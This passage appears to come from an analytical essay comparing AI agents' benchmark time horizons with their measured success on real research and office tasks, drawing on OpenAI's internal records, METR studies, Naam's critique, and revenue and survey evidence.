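Such a gap can arise because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much code in the same time. If coding takes up 36% of the work and everything else takes as long as before, making coding 2.8 times as fast reduces the total by 23%, so a team could publish 30% more releases. Even instant coding would leave 64% of the work, which limits how much a better coding agent could add.

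OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research. As agents take over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and limit progress. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company notes that they also had much more computing power than in 2025.

### Whole tasks completed inside AI companies

OpenAI's records of its researchers' requests come closest to measuring how often agents do whole tasks alone. For the September 2026 report, an AI classifier used these records to estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

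Success rates can also include tasks that the agent completed with human help. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If 60% of tasks succeed and half of those needed help, the agent succeeds without help on 30% of tasks. That lower figure is right for judging how far a company could do without people, but too low for judging time saved, because one short correction may have rescued a day's work.

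The OpenAI report from November found that the rate at which agents completed tasks on their own at least doubled between March and October, both for tasks of two to four hours and for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents were good at monitoring training runs but succeeded at only 35% of requests to launch them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they successfully answered 72% of technical questions but fulfilled only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models.

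### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam estimates the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Extrapolating from the ECI gives horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and about six hours for Google (41 times as long).

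The two success rates that OpenAI published for October allow a rough check. Take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. The logits of 46% and 35% are −0.16 and −0.62, so success falls by 0.46 logits when the task length doubles. Extending this curve to shorter tasks gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives:

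| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

A curve through two points is a crude estimate, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Naam's 16 minutes also includes an upward adjustment, so OpenAI's unadjusted figure must be lower than this curve suggests. But the calculation supports his claim of a large gap and shows how much its size depends on the success rate. At 50%, the benchmark horizon of roughly 40 hours is 18 times the real-task horizon, rather than 33 times.

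The choice matters even more for the rate of growth. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the index or METR's trend would predict. The table shows the same slow growth at 80%, but at 50% the horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace METR has measured on its benchmarks. Both results come from the same four percentages. They differ because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones between March and October, which flattened the curve.

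The 80% horizon is also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If agents often fail at ten-minute requests because the instructions are vague or a tool is broken, their 80% horizon stays short no matter how good they become at long tasks. Correcting a few failures on trivial tasks nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon in METR's data, and real work probably contains many more failures of this kind.

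If the gap stayed constant, real work would only lag behind the benchmarks by a fixed time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. The disagreement about growth therefore matters more for forecasts than the factor of 33.

### How much of the gap can be explained?

Part of the gap may come from Naam's use of extrapolated horizons. The last 80% horizon he takes from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, so using a measured horizon would remove about half of the gap, although the two numbers describe different models.

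The next explanation is that experts work faster. METR measures its tasks by how long a capable newcomer would take, while an AI researcher's tasks may be measured by how long that researcher would take. Naam cites an estimate that experts can be up to ten times as fast, and argues that his gaps are much larger than that. Dividing them by ten would leave gaps of 3.3 and 4.1. METR found factors of 5 to 18 on its own code, which would shrink the OpenAI gap to between 1.8 and 6.6.

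This correction works only if the companies' estimates refer to experts. OpenAI's September report describes task length only as the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier estimated times for newcomers, expert speed doesn't explain any of the gap. Random error in the human times can't explain a gap this large either. Even the systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested, which was as big as the typical difference between people, changed horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

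Real work also includes ambiguous and impossible requests, which lower success rates and which benchmark designers try to remove. Naam adjusts for these and for faulty tools, and reports that his main conclusions don't change. If one request in ten at OpenAI was impossible, agents would have succeeded at 51% of the possible tasks of two to four hours and 39% of those of four to eight hours. The same calculation as before would then give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16, which is a big change for such a small share of bad requests but far less than 33-fold.

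Whether to make the adjustment depends on what the measure is for. An agent shouldn't be penalized for failing an impossible task. But working out what a vague request means is part of a research assistant's job, so a measure of usefulness should probably count failures on vague requests.

Changes in the mix of tasks can raise or lower the figures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. But people also give better agents harder work, and OpenAI noted in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If tasks also became harder within each range of length, the success rates understate the improvement.

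Benchmarks are also likely to be easier than real work of the same length. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limits that developers can turn any automatically graded task into training material, and that they train models heavily on such tasks. A benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world ability would therefore require more realistic training tasks than AI companies have built. Benchmark tasks also need little background knowledge and have clearer goals than real work.

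METR saw some of this effect in its first data, when it rated how "messy" its tasks were. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are from early 2025 or earlier, so the 30% figure is out of date. Models still do worse on METR's newer judgment tasks than on coding, as Newsroom America reported in November.

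OpenAI's records also allow a small test of the ECI. On the company's internal version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or nearly ten points over seven months. At the earlier rate of 4.5 points per doubling, the 50% horizon should have doubled about 2.1 times, but on the real tasks it doubled 1.4 times. For the 80% horizon, Naam's rule of five points per doubling predicts 1.9 doublings, while the estimate from OpenAI's data is 0.4. The index therefore predicted the direction of change but overestimated its size, by about half at the 50% level and by far more at 80%. The test covers only one company over seven months, during which its mix of work changed, and almost any measure that rose during 2026 would have predicted the direction.

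### Horizons in other kinds of work

Even a horizon that predicted success in software perfectly might not predict it elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons from existing results in several kinds of work:

| Kind of work | 50% horizon of leading models in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
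| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving a Tesla | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Many of the benchmarks had only an overall score, so METR had to assume that success fell by 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, as it does on METR's own tasks. The assumed slope can change the estimated horizon a lot. If an agent solves 35% of tasks that each take 30 minutes, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 15 minutes, while a slope of 0.3 gives 7 minutes.

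Agents' time horizons for operating a computer were about two years behind those for software and mathematics. The OSWorld benchmark paper found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. A short horizon in one kind of work may therefore result from one weakness, and it could lengthen quickly once developers fix that weakness.

Video length barely predicted whether a model would answer questions about the video correctly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that a longer video doesn't add many steps to the task, since the question stays about the same length. Price was no better a guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, the freelance coding benchmark, o1's success had no significant correlation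 with what the job paid. A payout-weighted score still measures what an agent would earn, but an agent that can do $500 jobs isn't necessarily close to doing $1,000 jobs.

The tests covered only a small part of the economy. METR notes that these benchmarks mostly omit the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

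In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens and colleagues tested AI models on ordinary office work. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations and collected over 17,000 judgments of the models' work from people who do those jobs. The success rate fell only gradually as tasks got longer. On tasks of three to four hours, models from mid-2024 produced minimally acceptable work about half the time, and models from the third quarter of 2025 did so about 65% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian cite the paper as a challenge to the time horizon outside software.

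These results would make a time horizon very unstable. A rise in the success rate from 50% to 65% is 0.62 logits. If success falls by 0.6 logits each time task length doubles, as on METR's tasks, that gain doubles the horizon. If it falls by only 0.1 logits, the same gain makes the horizon 73 times as long. An employer would learn more from the plain success rate. Where longer tasks aren't harder for agents, METR suggests measuring how fast agents complete tasks or how much more productive they make people.

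On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with project length either, although agents failed at most projects. Both studies suggest that outside software, the kind of task matters more than how long it takes. Their success rates differ so much partly because Mertens and colleagues chose text tasks and asked for acceptable work, while the Remote Labor Index includes animation and architecture and compares agents with specialists.

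### Revenue as a yardstick

Revenue is some evidence of usefulness, because companies wouldn't keep paying for agents that didn't help them. In its August 2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. According to Ho and colleagues' formula, the same rise makes the time horizon about ten times as long. If both relations held, revenue would grow in proportion to the time horizon, and at the recent pace of 15 points a year, both would grow about tenfold annually.

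But two series that rise steadily always correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. If the index gains 15 points every year and revenue triples every year, the logarithm of revenue plotted against the index is a straight line. It would also be a straight line plotted against the number of years since 2023. More years of steady growth would not strengthen the evidence.

A better test would be whether revenue grew unusually fast after the index had risen unusually fast. Another would be whether the company with the higher score gained customers from its rivals in the following months. These comparisons remove the common trend, but there are few of them, because few companies sell leading models and large-scale sales began only a few years ago. Higher revenue may also lead to higher scores, since a company with more revenue can buy more computing power and train a better model.

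Revenue also depends on prices. If competition halves the price of an agent and customers use it as before, its vendor's revenue halves while its usefulness stays the same. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* (2026) argues that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value. The company has an interest in that argument. Customers can also spend more because an agent needs more attempts or because they are experimenting.

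In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents that would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Agent running time per researcher had risen elevenfold since May. This growth suggests that the researchers find agents valuable, but OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models, and individual researchers may not have to weigh the cost against other uses of the money.

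Asking people what they would give up to keep a tool measures its value more directly. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organization, the median respondent said they would trade 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. These trades were hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time on tasks they had just finished.
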